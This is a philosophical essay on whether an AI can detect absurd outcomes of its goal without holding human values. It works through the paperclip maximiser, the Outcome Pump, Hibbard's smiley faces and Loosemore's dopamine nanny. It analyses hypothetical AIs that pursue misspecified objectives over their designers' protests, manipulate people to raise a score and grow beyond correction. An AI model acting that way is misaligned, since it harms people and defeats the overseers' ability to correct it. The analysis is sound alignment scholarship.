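# Whether an AI system can detect absurd consequences of a goal without already holding human values

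## The paperclip example and the three meanings of "having human values"

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make paperclips and which is capable enough to pursue that goal without limit. It uses up the available steel and then the rest of the planet, including people, because their bodies contain usable atoms. A common objection is that a machine clever enough to do this would be clever enough to realise that nobody wanted it. Whether the objection works depends on whether the system could recognise the outcome as absurd, or as contrary to what people meant, by reasoning alone, or would first need some part of human values.

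### Two thought experiments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used paperclips as an example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The first example illustrates the claim that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence, meaning a mind far better than the best human minds in practically every field, could have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers give a superintelligence this goal through a big mistake in designing its goal system, and it starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

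No one in either passage asks the machine, in words, for paperclips. But many readers thought the story was about an AI told to make them, according to Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference page on a website for AI safety research. The page credits the first telling to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since described a different lesson. In his version, the humans give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to the humans, so there is no instruction about paperclips for it to misread.

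Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) contains the other standard example. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and cannot go in after her. You have an Outcome Pump, a small time machine that keeps resetting time until an outcome you specified occurs. You control it with a "future function", which gives each outcome a probability of reset. If it assigns a fair coin toss a 99% chance of reset for heads and 1% for tails, the odds move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

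The pump does not accept instructions in English, so you identify your mother's body with a photograph and a pattern matcher, and make the reset probability fall as her distance from the centre of the building grows. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which gives that outcome a very low reset probability. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which you press it has a reset probability of nearly 1, but a burning beam crushes you before you reach it.

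Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". People later cited the essay as proof that Yudkowsky had expected superintelligent machines to be bad at understanding human values. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note denying this and pointing out that the essay's device, the Outcome Pump, is not an AI. The essay is about how much information it takes to specify what people value, which bears on the goals designers must instil in a system. Because the Outcome Pump contains no reasoner, it cannot show that a reasoner would miss the absurdity. It does show how much a short formula leaves out, and that the formula's author fails to notice the omission because a human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building.

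### Instructions and objective functions

Much of the dispute over these stories comes from treating an instruction and an objective function as the same thing. An instruction is a piece of language with a literal reading, which is whatever satisfies the words taken without context, and an intended reading, which is what the speaker meant and would accept as carrying it out. An objective function is the formula or learned criterion a system uses to rank outcomes.

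When a factory manager is told to "make paperclips", the manager fills in the unstated requirements: make a sensible number, use wire the firm has paid for, and don't kill anyone. Now suppose a system ranks possible worlds solely by *n*(*w*), the number of paperclips in world *w*, with higher numbers ranked higher. It would rank a world with a trillion and one paperclips and no people above a world with a trillion paperclips and eight billion people. The system hasn't misread the formula, which doesn't include population.

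Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the same diagnosis in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), explaining that the goal in such cases lacks information about some of the dimensions people care about. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values.

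Even careful writers group the two kinds of case together. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses both King Midas and a boat-racing program as examples of what goes wrong when an AI follows instructions. Midas asked in words for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a sensible listener could have worked out that he did not mean his food. The program was given no sentence to interpret, only a score to maximise in a video game called CoastRunners. It went round in circles endlessly, scoring highly without finishing the race.

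Training gives a present-day chatbot dispositions about how to treat requests, and a user then types a request. How the chatbot interprets "make paperclips" is a separate question from what its training has disposed it to do with that interpretation.

### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, named by Bostrom (2012) in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at every point on the graph. The thesis challenges the expectation that a superintelligence would know better than to pursue an absurd goal.

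Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his narrow definition of intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, but observes that the man could still be an excellent planner. A paperclip goal might be absurd in the same way without making an agent any worse at getting paperclips. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire supports Bostrom's thesis, but the thesis does not require it. Even if certain moral beliefs do motivate whoever has them, an agent could have stronger opposing desires, or could be highly intelligent and never acquire those beliefs.

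*Orthogonality Thesis*, an Alignment Forum page edited by Yudkowsky and others, argues for the thesis with a thought experiment. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many. An agent that wants paperclips without payment can do the same calculations. The strong form of the thesis adds that such an agent needs no blind spot or mental defect to keep pursuing paperclips. The page contrasts this with the belief that an AI built to make paperclips would think about its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life.

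Several critics doubt that the thesis describes the machines people will build. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that "maximize paperclips" is badly underspecified. It leaves open whether staples count, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or a clip in a world with no paper left. Programmers cannot settle every such case ahead of time, so the machine must reason about what its final goal is, and Petersen thinks ethics can enter into that reasoning. This argument seems strongest for goals stated in loose everyday terms and weakest for a formula that already fixes what counts.

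Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, holds that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they absorb human values along with knowledge from the text they learn from. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that reason alone cannot compel a mind that starts with no assumptions. But it argues that among competing agents, goals that favour intelligence itself would win out over making paperclips, though those goals might not be compatible with humans.

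These objections are mostly about which minds are likely, while Bostrom's claim is about which are possible, and he adds in a footnote that a mind can be possible without being easy to build. The paperclip question needs only a modest version of the thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives one such version, which is that being very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that a trained system has human welfare, or anything else in particular, as a final goal.

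The thesis also leaves open what such a system would *know*. An excellent predictor ought to be able to predict people's horror at the paperclip plan. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggests asking a superintelligence to help work out "the real intention of our request".

### Holding values, modelling them and building them in

Heylighen's word "absorb" could mean that a language model becomes motivated by human values, or only that it learns what they are. The phrase "having human values" can have either meaning, or a third that involves neither being motivated by the values nor knowing them.

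Holding a value means being disposed to promote or protect something. Having a model of values means having accurate beliefs about what people want or would reject, whether or not those beliefs move you to act. A built-in assumption is a prior, bias or rule, from design or training, that lets a system choose between interpretations that fit the evidence equally well.

Suppose a woman has to empty her late mother's flat and leaves a note for whoever comes to help: "Get rid of everything." A cousin who loves her and wants to spare her pain throws out a dented biscuit tin, not knowing that it is the object she most wants to keep. The cousin has the right value but lacks an accurate model of what matters to her. An antiques dealer can tell which letters the family would be heartbroken to lose, but steals them because the stamps will sell. The dealer has an accurate model but doesn't hold the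 value. Or a clearance firm sends a man who has never met the family and doesn't think about them. He follows the firm's rule that photographs, jewellery and handwritten papers go into a box for the client, whatever the note says. The rule saves the letters but doesn't cover the tin.

The note alone didn't make clear whether "everything" included the letters. The man settled the question by applying the firm's rule, which required neither affection nor insight. But somebody at the firm wrote that rule after learning what upsets bereaved clients, so he was still relying indirectly on human values.

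Software has had such rules for decades. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a command on an old Symbolics Lisp Machine called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". When the user typed it after an error, the machine tried to guess the intended command, and it was right surprisingly often. Presumably this worked because its programmers knew which mistakes people tend to make.

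The dealer example shows that a system could detect an unwanted result without holding the values that make it unwanted. It is much less clear that a system could do so with neither a model of values nor built-in assumptions.

### Five steps in one judgement

A machine with a paperclip goal has to do at least five things to reach the conclusion "They can't have meant that," even though the conclusion feels like a single thought.

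1. Derive the consequence. The system works out that its plan, carried far enough, turns people into paperclips. This takes physics and foresight.
2. Compare the consequence with the goal. If the goal is a bare count of paperclips there is no conflict to find, and the outcome scores very well.
3. Attribute an intention. Somebody wrote the words or the formula and wanted something by it, perhaps enough stock to fill an order. Gabriel thinks that grasping the intention behind an instruction may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning.
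4. Classify the consequence as one the person would reject. Knowing that the factory owner wanted stock does not by itself establish that dead customers are worse than late deliveries. Such judgements can be very fine-grained: *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* asks whether saving the mother would be all right if the family dog ran for a fireman and died under a car.
5. Let the verdict change the action. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, as Soares remarks, and do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

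A breakdown at any of these points can produce the same catastrophe, which is one reason people misunderstand each other when they argue about it. The Outcome Pump never attributes an intention to anyone. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser might get the first four steps right and still carry on making paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter in Bostrom's later book, gives a similar example, in which people ask an AI to make them smile and it manipulates their facial muscles because its goal is the smiles, even though it knows what they meant.

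Language models can already judge the paperclip story correctly when it is described to them in words. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) gave Google's Gemini model the dilemma of an AI that could convert all atoms, including those in humans, into paperclips, along with a "constitution", a list of written principles drawn from science fiction plots. Like the human judges, Gemini accepted answers such as halting to ask the creators for clarification and rejected putting paperclips above everything else. Across all the dilemmas, its judgments matched people's 95.8% of the time with a constitution and 79.4% without one. Under an adversarial prompt, agreement without a constitution was 23.3%.

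Gemini had more than reasoning to draw on, since it had learned from human writing and the constitution added explicit ethical rules. The 23.3% figure probably reflects a change in how the model used its knowledge of people, because a hostile prompt presumably doesn't erase that knowledge. The questionnaire also tested only which answers the model marked as acceptable, not whether it would act on those judgments.

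If a system could complete all five steps by reasoning alone, it would gain this safeguard as it became more intelligent, and would tend to correct a botched goal. If any step needs more than reasoning, someone has to supply what is missing, and greater intelligence without it would only make the system better at making paperclips. What they must supply depends on the step. Data about people can improve a model of values, but a built-in assumption has to come from design or training, as does the disposition to act on either the model or the assumption. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people could leave many questions of interpretation to a superintelligence but would still have to choose its top-level goal themselves.

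## What logic alone can show about a goal and its consequences

Writing down the goal of making paperclips and the outcome of turning people into paperclips as separate statements shows that they don't contradict each other. If they did, a system that reasoned well enough would find the contradiction without being taught anything about people. Writing them down also shows what a machine would have to add before it could conclude that it should stop.

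### The paperclip goal as a set of premises

Let G be the goal "maximise the number of paperclips" and let C be the outcome in which people become paperclips. Statements contradict each other only if they cannot all be true together. So if there is even one possible situation in which a machine achieves G, the laws of physics hold and C happens, there is no contradiction.

Suppose the machine can bring about any of three worlds, all of which physics allows. In world *a* it does nothing and there are no paperclips. In world *b* it makes a million paperclips and everyone goes on living. In world *c* it uses up the Earth, including its people, to make about 10²⁷ paperclips. World *c* has the most paperclips, so given these options, G requires C. Both are true in world *c*, so they are consistent. A more intelligent machine could search for a contradiction faster, but it wouldn't find one, because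 valid reasoning never derives a contradiction from consistent statements.

Now suppose that a factory owner gave the machine its goal. "Do not bring about C" follows once the machine has three more premises.

| Premise | Type | New conclusion | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner intends only outcomes that she would call a good year for the factory | Fact about her values | Nothing about C yet | She is an artist who wants a planet of paperclips and doesn't care about the factory |
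| She would not call C a good year for the factory | Fact about her values | She does not intend C | She hates everyone and would be delighted |
| Bring about only outcomes that the owner intends | Directive | Do not bring about C | A rival firm built the machine, and it takes no orders from her |

None of these premises is a logical truth, because for each one the last column describes a coherent case in which it fails. The machine has to learn the facts about the owner from evidence, and it also needs assumptions to do so, because the AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not settle what someone wants. The directive is different from these facts, since a machine could know exactly what the owner intends and, like the antiques dealer, not be motivated by it.

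The definition of "instruction" doesn't give a machine the aim of carrying instructions out. The directive may be part of that definition, since you haven't carried out an instruction if you have done something the speaker never meant, but then the definition only settles whether the machine has carried out an instruction.

However, the machine still has G. In the example, G requires world *c* and the new directive forbids it, so the machine cannot satisfy both. The machine can detect this conflict by logic alone, but it could remove the conflict by dropping either G or the directive. To keep the directive and treat G as a clumsy statement of what the owner wanted, the machine needs a built-in assumption about which takes priority.

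### From "is" to "ought"

The step from the owner's intentions to the directive raises a problem that David Hume described in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume complained that writers on morality slip from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers now use the name Hume's Law for the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion.

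In 1960, the logician Arthur Prior published counterexamples to this simple version of the law. *Barriers to Entailment* (Pigden, 2025), a review of the philosopher Gillian Russell's book of the same name, presents two of them as a dilemma. "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails the mixed statement "Tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot", because an "or" statement is true whenever either half is. If the mixed statement counts as moral, a moral conclusion has followed from a non-moral premise. If it doesn't, it can be combined with the premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and these two non-moral premises entail the moral conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

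Nobody thinks tea consumption bears on who should be shot, so logicians have tried to state the law more carefully. Pigden's own repair, from 1989, relies on the fact that the first inference stays valid if you replace the shooting clause with any other, such as "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". The drawback, which Pigden acknowledges, is that this repair requires denying that "ought" can be a logical word like "and" or "all".

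Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* gives a repair without that drawback. A model in her logic contains a set of possible worlds, some of which are "superb", meaning they meet the normative standards. "It ought to be that *p*" is true when *p* holds in every superb world. An S-shift changes which worlds are superb and leaves everything else alone. Russell calls a statement normative if, in at least one model, an S-shift can turn it from true to false. Her theorem is that a normative conclusion φ does not follow from a set Γ of non-normative premises unless φ is still true after every S-shift of every model of Γ.

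This approach handles both of Prior's arguments. No S-shift changes how much tea the English drink, so the first argument falls under the "unless" clause. In the second, an S-shift can falsify the mixed premise, so the premises were already normative. *Barriers to Consequence* (2010), an earlier version of the approach that Russell wrote with Greg Restall, used a stricter definition that left mixed statements out of both categories. Critics pointed out that it therefore couldn't rule out deriving such statements from plain facts.

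The same method works on the paperclip example. Suppose there are three worlds, *a*, *b* and *c*, where *a* is the actual world and *b* is the only superb one. Then "C ought not to happen" is true. If *c* is the only superb world instead, "C ought not to happen" becomes false, but every descriptive fact stays the same, including the laws of physics and that the owner doesn't intend C. So no collection of such facts entails that C ought not to happen.

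The machine does start with one normative premise, because G amounts to "there ought to be as many paperclips as possible". But when *c* is the only superb world, G is true and "C ought not to happen" is false, so the second statement doesn't follow from G, even combined with all the facts.

The "unless" clause does allow some conclusions about what ought to be. In Russell's logic, whatever is necessary is also obligatory, so if C were impossible, it would follow that C ought not to happen. This inference doesn't help the people in the story, who are in danger because C is possible.

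The theorem doesn't imply that values are mere opinion. Pigden notes that similar theorems separate statements about the past from statements about the future, and nobody concludes that statements about the future can't be true. "Killing people for their atoms is wrong" might be as true as any claim in physics, but the machine would still have to get it from somewhere other than logic and descriptive facts.

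Hume also argued that a preference cannot be irrational in itself. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he wrote that it is not unreasonable to prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to having one's finger scratched. He thought a passion was unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief about what exists or led someone to choose means that wouldn't achieve the end. He gave the example of someone who wants a fruit because they think it tastes excellent, and stops wanting it once convinced that it doesn't.

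A factory manager's wish for paperclips is like the wish for the fruit. The manager wants them because of a belief that customers will buy them, and would stop wanting them on learning that nobody will. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips for their own sake has no such belief to correct, and if its plan will produce the paperclips, neither of Hume's two faults applies.

Hume also has an explanation for why the paperclip outcome still *feels* illogical. He thought that people easily mistake calm desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, for reason, because neither produces noticeable emotion. If he is right, a person who finds the plan absurd may be relying on a value while feeling that they are only thinking clearly.

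### Attempts to get norms from reason itself

Immanuel Kant thought that reason supplies a moral law, and that immoral action involves a contradiction. To test an action, he asks whether you could will that everyone act on your maxim, a principle of the form "I will do this action for that purpose". In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) turned this test into a formal logic, hoping that a machine could use it to judge actions without a list of moral rules.

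Philosophers disagree about what sort of contradiction Kant meant. The action could become inconceivable when everyone does it, as promising would if everyone promised falsely. On that reading it is hard to rule out murder, which needs no social practice to exist. Or the contradiction could be with a purpose that all rational beings naturally have, such as happiness. Olson adopts a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone with that purpose did the same.

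In one of Olson's examples, Karli plans to murder the other candidate for a job so that she can have it securely. If everyone who wanted a job did this, somebody would murder Karli, and she would not have the job securely. The proof needs two background facts: murdering rivals secures a job only if nobody murders you, and someone else wants to have this job instead of Karli.

Olson does not discuss paperclips, but we can test the maxim "I will turn humans into paperclips so that there are as many paperclips as possible" by imagining that every agent with this purpose acts on it. Karli's plan failed because her rivals wanted the job for themselves. Paperclip maximisers don't care who makes the paperclips, so the plan would still work if they all followed it, and the maxim passes the test.

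If the machine's maxim is instead to turn every *agent* into paperclips, the universal version applies to the machine too, so it has to will its own destruction. Olson's logic includes a rule that willing anything requires being alive, so if a running machine counts as alive, there is a contradiction and the maxim fails. Humans die under both maxims, so the verdict depends on whether the machine puts its victims in the same category as itself.

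Olson acknowledges this weakness. The murder maxim might pass if it described the victim's death as destroying "a collection of cells", and choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement. The circumstances of an action raise a similar difficulty. The system in *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) includes them in the maxim, so a maxim might be to promise falsely *when strapped for cash*. Olson leaves them out because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want.

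The test is also an axiom in Olson's logic, so a machine that lacks this axiom can ignore the result without contradicting itself. A Kantian would answer that every rational agent is already committed to the test, but they would need a further argument to show this. The American philosophers Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard tried to provide such arguments.

Gewirth starts from the fact that I act for purposes. I must regard my purposes as good, at least for me. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods and claim a right to them. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent, so I have to grant the same right to every other agent. According to Gewirth, anyone who acts and denies this conclusion contradicts himself.

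Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) argue in *Safety without alignment* that Gewirth's conclusion would bind any artificial general intelligence as well as any human. They expect values that people impose on a system to fade as it develops, while its rationality only increases. If they are right, a paperclip maximiser that accepted the conclusion would have to leave people alone, and would do so more reliably as it got smarter.

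Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, put the argument into a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. It checks in under a second on an ordinary laptop, but only with some premises that Gewirth had not stated:

- If something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, and is possible, then it ought to be so.
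- If something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible. This amends the familiar principle that "ought" implies "can".
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is no longer possible.

The premise about goodness seems to me the weak point, or at least the point at which a paperclip maximiser would reject the argument. Electricity and freedom from interference are good for the machine in the sense that it needs them. It can seek them, and predict who is likely to cut the power, without ever thinking that anyone *ought* to leave the power on. If it never claims a right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant that right to people.

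A defender could reply that the premise is part of what "good" means to anyone who acts. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller class it among their "meaning postulates", but they say that they aren't trying to defend Gewirth's theory. They also used a program to find a small model in which all the axioms hold. This proves that the axioms are consistent with one another, but not that rejecting them would be inconsistent.

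Korsgaard tries to derive norms from what it takes to act at all. She describes agency as the capacity for self-constitution, which means making yourself into a unified agent by acting on principles. She argues that doing this properly commits you to Kant's law. Philosophers call such theories constitutivist because they treat certain norms as part of what action is, just as the rules of chess are part of what chess is.

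The best-known objection comes from Enoch's *Agency, shmagency* (2006). He imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. If told that it isn't really acting, the shmagent can ask why it should want to be an agent. Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces by different rules may not be playing chess, but that alone gives them no reason to switch to the standard rules. If a paperclip maximiser turned out to be a shmagent, it would not count as an agent, but it would still make paperclips.

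Constitutivists have answers to this. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency can give agents authoritative reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) holds that both sides misunderstand where the norm's authority comes from, and so overrate the objection. Even if these answers succeed, constitutivism protects the factory's neighbours only if the machine has the essential aim and that aim rules out killing them.

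Sharon Street doubts that it would. She agrees with Korsgaard that what you have reason to do depends on your own evaluative point of view, but denies that any particular values follow from simply having one. In 2009 she argued that a person could coherently be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, like Parfit's man. Another standard example is a Caligula who thinks he has reason to torture people for fun, and whose judgements are all consistent. Street's view implies that he does have that reason, and many critics reject the view because of this. But one can agree with the critics that Caligula is wrong and still find no contradiction in his thinking, and the same would be true of a consistent paperclip maximiser.

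### Contradictions that logic can find

Logic can still help check a goal by showing, for example, that "make exactly a hundred paperclips in total" and "make exactly two hundred paperclips in total" contradict each other. If the AI researcher Richard Loosemore is right that a literal-minded superintelligence would be incoherent by design, a machine could also find that fault by reasoning.

A machine that misses such a conflict and reasons in classical logic could derive any conclusion, because contradictory premises entail everything in that logic. Russell gives the example that *p* and not-*p* together entail that *q* ought to be so, whatever *q* is. Given a contradictory order, the machine could derive both "spare the people" and "use the people". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller avoided this problem by choosing a logic of obligation that can handle inconsistent information.

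Given the relevant facts, a machine can also use logic to rule out an obligation to do something impossible. If "ought" implies "can", and the machine can't make more paperclips than there are atoms, then it isn't obliged to.

A machine can check for plans that defeat their own goal in the same way, once it knows enough about causes and effects. This is Hume's case of choosing means that won't achieve the end. A paperclip maximiser that melts down its only furnace for the steel will end up with fewer paperclips, and it can work that out without caring about anything else. This could protect people while humans run the power stations, since killing them would stop production. The protection would end once the machine had robots that could do the work.

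People are safer if the goal mentions them, but the wording matters a great deal. The goal "every office worker has a box of paperclips" doesn't contradict C, because in standard logic a statement about every office worker is true if there are no office workers. The goal "at least a million living office workers each have a box of paperclips" does contradict C, and a machine could discover that by reasoning alone, which would give it grounds to spare a million office workers.

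## The argument that a literal-minded superintelligence would contradict itself

Making paperclips is consistent with turning people into paperclips, but the machine could still contradict itself. A machine that can outwit all of humanity must know a lot about how its own reasoning can go wrong. Some critics think that if it continues with a plan that everyone around it calls a mistake, it contradicts what it knows about itself. This is probably the strongest case for detecting absurdity by reasoning alone, because it doesn't appeal to anything people value.

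### Hibbard and the smiley faces

The dispute began with a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as fixed emotional values. In a draft chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces.

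Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that the scenario contradicts itself because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell human smiles from smiley faces, since the images contain different pixels. But this isn't enough to sort images the way somebody wants, because nothing in an image marks it as a good or bad example. Suppose programmers label three human smiles "plus" and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car "minus". A rule that accepts only human smiles fits the labels perfectly, but so does a rule that also accepts smiley faces.

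Yudkowsky (2008) showed in *Magical Categories* that an enormous number of rules fit the same labelled images. A black-and-white image with 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. Call this number N. A rule sorts every image into yes or no, so there are 2ᴺ possible rules. Each new labelled image rules out half of the remaining rules, so a million labelled images reduce the exponent N by only a million. The machine's choice among the rest depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others.

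Yudkowsky also tells a story, possibly apocryphal, about a US Army neural network that was trained on photographs to detect camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the ones without were taken on sunny days, so the network learned to detect clouds. A much larger network would have made the same mistake. It was a mistake only because the army wanted to detect tanks rather than clouds.

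Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky's email three days later. People constantly rely on agreeing with each other about classifications, Hibbard wrote, and practically everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human. A sufficiently intelligent mind would learn this consensus "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans", meaning that the machine would have to be rewarded for agreeing with people.

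The condition makes Hibbard's proposal more plausible, but it also gives the machine a standard taken from people. Hibbard had already revised the design in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is from people's agreement. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, because the machine would now have to classify *agreement* and might count tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" as agreeing.

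### The doctrine of logical infallibility

Richard Loosemore looked for the contradiction in how the machine treats its own conclusions. His 2014 paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, discusses a superintelligence whose goal is to make people happy. It concludes that the best method is to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. In another version, it rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting in jars. The machine goes ahead even though everybody objects, including the engineers who built it.

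Loosemore argues that the machine would behave like this only if it treated its conclusions as beyond question, even when there is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong. He calls this the doctrine of logical infallibility. A machine that follows the doctrine can still have uncertain beliefs, such as that a plan has a 70% chance of working. But once it reaches a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may have been faulty.

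A superintelligence would know better, according to Loosemore, because it would be aware of five facts about itself:

- Many of its abstract concepts have no clear boundaries in the world.
- New information can overturn what it believes now.
- Its probabilities are open to many kinds of unavoidable error.
- Its reasoning methods may be under constant revision, and a revision can change its conclusions in unexpected ways.
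- It has limited resources and must cut its searches short, so a conclusion can depend on where it happened to stop.

The machine would therefore know that it is fallible while acting as if it were infallible, and Loosemore doubts that any coherent, intelligent system could tolerate this. He writes that because the fault is logical, critics "need say nothing about human values and morality".

A longer version from 2015, Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, adds that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence of a mistake in the case of the drip has presumably done the same thing many times before, and so would never have become superintelligent.

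Loosemore thinks people find the nanny scenario believable because they assume a particular design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. In this design, symbols stand for definite things in the world, and the system combines them into statements. A separate component stores the goals, also as statements. It chooses actions by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, so one badly worded goal can make the whole system go wrong.

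Loosemore's alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements influence one another through weak constraints and adjust until they settle into a state that satisfies those constraints as well as possible. Goals would work the same way, so the drip plan would have to fit with a great deal of other information, and no single statement could force the system to adopt it. Loosemore wrote in 2014 that no general intelligence of the logical design existed, and he counted the roughly seven billion humans as examples of the swarm design.

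He predicts that a logical AI would notice its contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm. It would do this to avoid becoming unstable, not to respect human values. As a side effect, code that compares its plans with its designers' intentions would have final control over what it does.

The seven billion people are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all have human values as well as human brains, and we can't tell which of the two stops them from putting each other in jars. Today's language models raise the same problem. They are neural networks, which are closer to the swarm design than to the logical one. Gemini rejected the paperclip plan, but it had learned from human writing. A swarm whose constraints were all about steel, wire and output would presumably settle into a state with a lot of paperclips.

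### Errors of belief and errors in a goal

Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the nanny that its reasoning can lead it to conclusions that conflict with the evidence, and that a design error which makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example. But a system wouldn't detect a badly chosen goal in the same way as a false belief.

Suppose a driver is going to see a friend in Newcastle upon Tyne but selects Newcastle-under-Lyme on her satnav by mistake. If the satnav's map shows a bridge that has collapsed, she will find out that the map is wrong when she reaches the river. But nothing about the roads will show that the destination is wrong, because it is wrong only relative to her plan to see her friend. A better satnav would only get her to the wrong town sooner. A satnav that could read her messages might discover the plan, but it would change course only if someone had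 designed it to put her plans above the destination she selected.

Most of Loosemore's five facts give the nanny reasons to check its beliefs about the world, such as whether the drip will raise its happiness score, whether the pumps will break down, and whether it has overlooked a better method. It could check all of this, fully accepting that it might be wrong, and still find that the drip scores highest.

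The fact about unclear concepts is more promising, because "happiness" could be one of them. If the machine's goal is to produce whatever people mean by the word, their protests are good evidence that it has misunderstood the word. But if its goal is a formula that measures dopamine, the protests don't show that it has misread the formula.

A reader who commented on Loosemore's longer version made a similar objection. The programmers write a predicate, B001, to represent benevolence, but people mean something else by the word, B002. The reader asked why a machine programmed to maximise B001 would switch to B002, even if it realised that the two differed. Loosemore replied that the gap between the code and the ordinary meaning is exactly the essay's subject, and that the reader was repeating the position it refutes. Another reader suggested that a drive to seek truth would make the machine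 care about actual benevolence. Such a drive might well lead the machine to accurate beliefs about B002, but it would not make the machine hold those values.

The argument about the machine's past has the same problem. False beliefs cause failures from the beginning, so a system has to correct them to become capable, but a bad goal may cause no trouble while the machine is weak. An earlier email from Yudkowsky applies this to the smiley faces. A young AI can't cover the galaxy in them, so nobody can mark that outcome as wrong, and by the time the AI can do it, it is too powerful to correct.

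### Objectives as definitions and as evidence

Two hypothetical machines have the same information and reason equally well. The definition machine treats its happiness formula as the definition of what it should achieve, while the evidence machine treats the formula as evidence of what the programmers meant. Both can choose between the drip, which scores 100 on the formula, and ordinary help such as curing diseases, which scores 60.

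The evidence machine considers two hypotheses. If the programmers meant pleasant feelings, the formula's scores are right. If they meant lives that people would choose for themselves, help is still worth 60 but the drip is worth −100. The machine starts out 90% confident in the first hypothesis, so it gives the drip an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 80. That is more than the 60 for help, so at this point both machines prefer the drip.

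Then everyone protests. Suppose the evidence machine thinks there was only a 5% chance of this if the programmers meant pleasant feelings, and a 95% chance if they meant chosen lives. Its confidence in pleasant feelings falls to

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

The expected value of the drip is now about −36, so the machine switches to curing diseases.

The definition machine, too, learns from the protest that the programmers hate its plan and may try to stop it. But the drip still scores about 100 and help about 60, after allowing for any trouble the protesters might cause. The machine hasn't claimed to be infallible or contradicted anything it knows. Awareness of its own fallibility would save people only if it recognized that it might be wrong about what it was supposed to do.

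The evidence machine updated by pure reasoning, but it also needed three things that reasoning didn't supply. Its list of hypotheses had to include the one about chosen lives, because no protest could raise a probability that started at zero. It needed a rough model of when people protest, which is part of a model of values. And somebody had to build in the aim of doing what the programmers meant.

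### Why happiness is an easier case than paperclips

Loosemore's choice of example helps his argument. A machine with the goal of making people happy has to track their feelings, and on most readings of "happy", a terrified crowd counts against the goal. Even the definition machine has some reason to take the terror into account, though it may calculate that fifty years of dopamine outweigh a day of terror.

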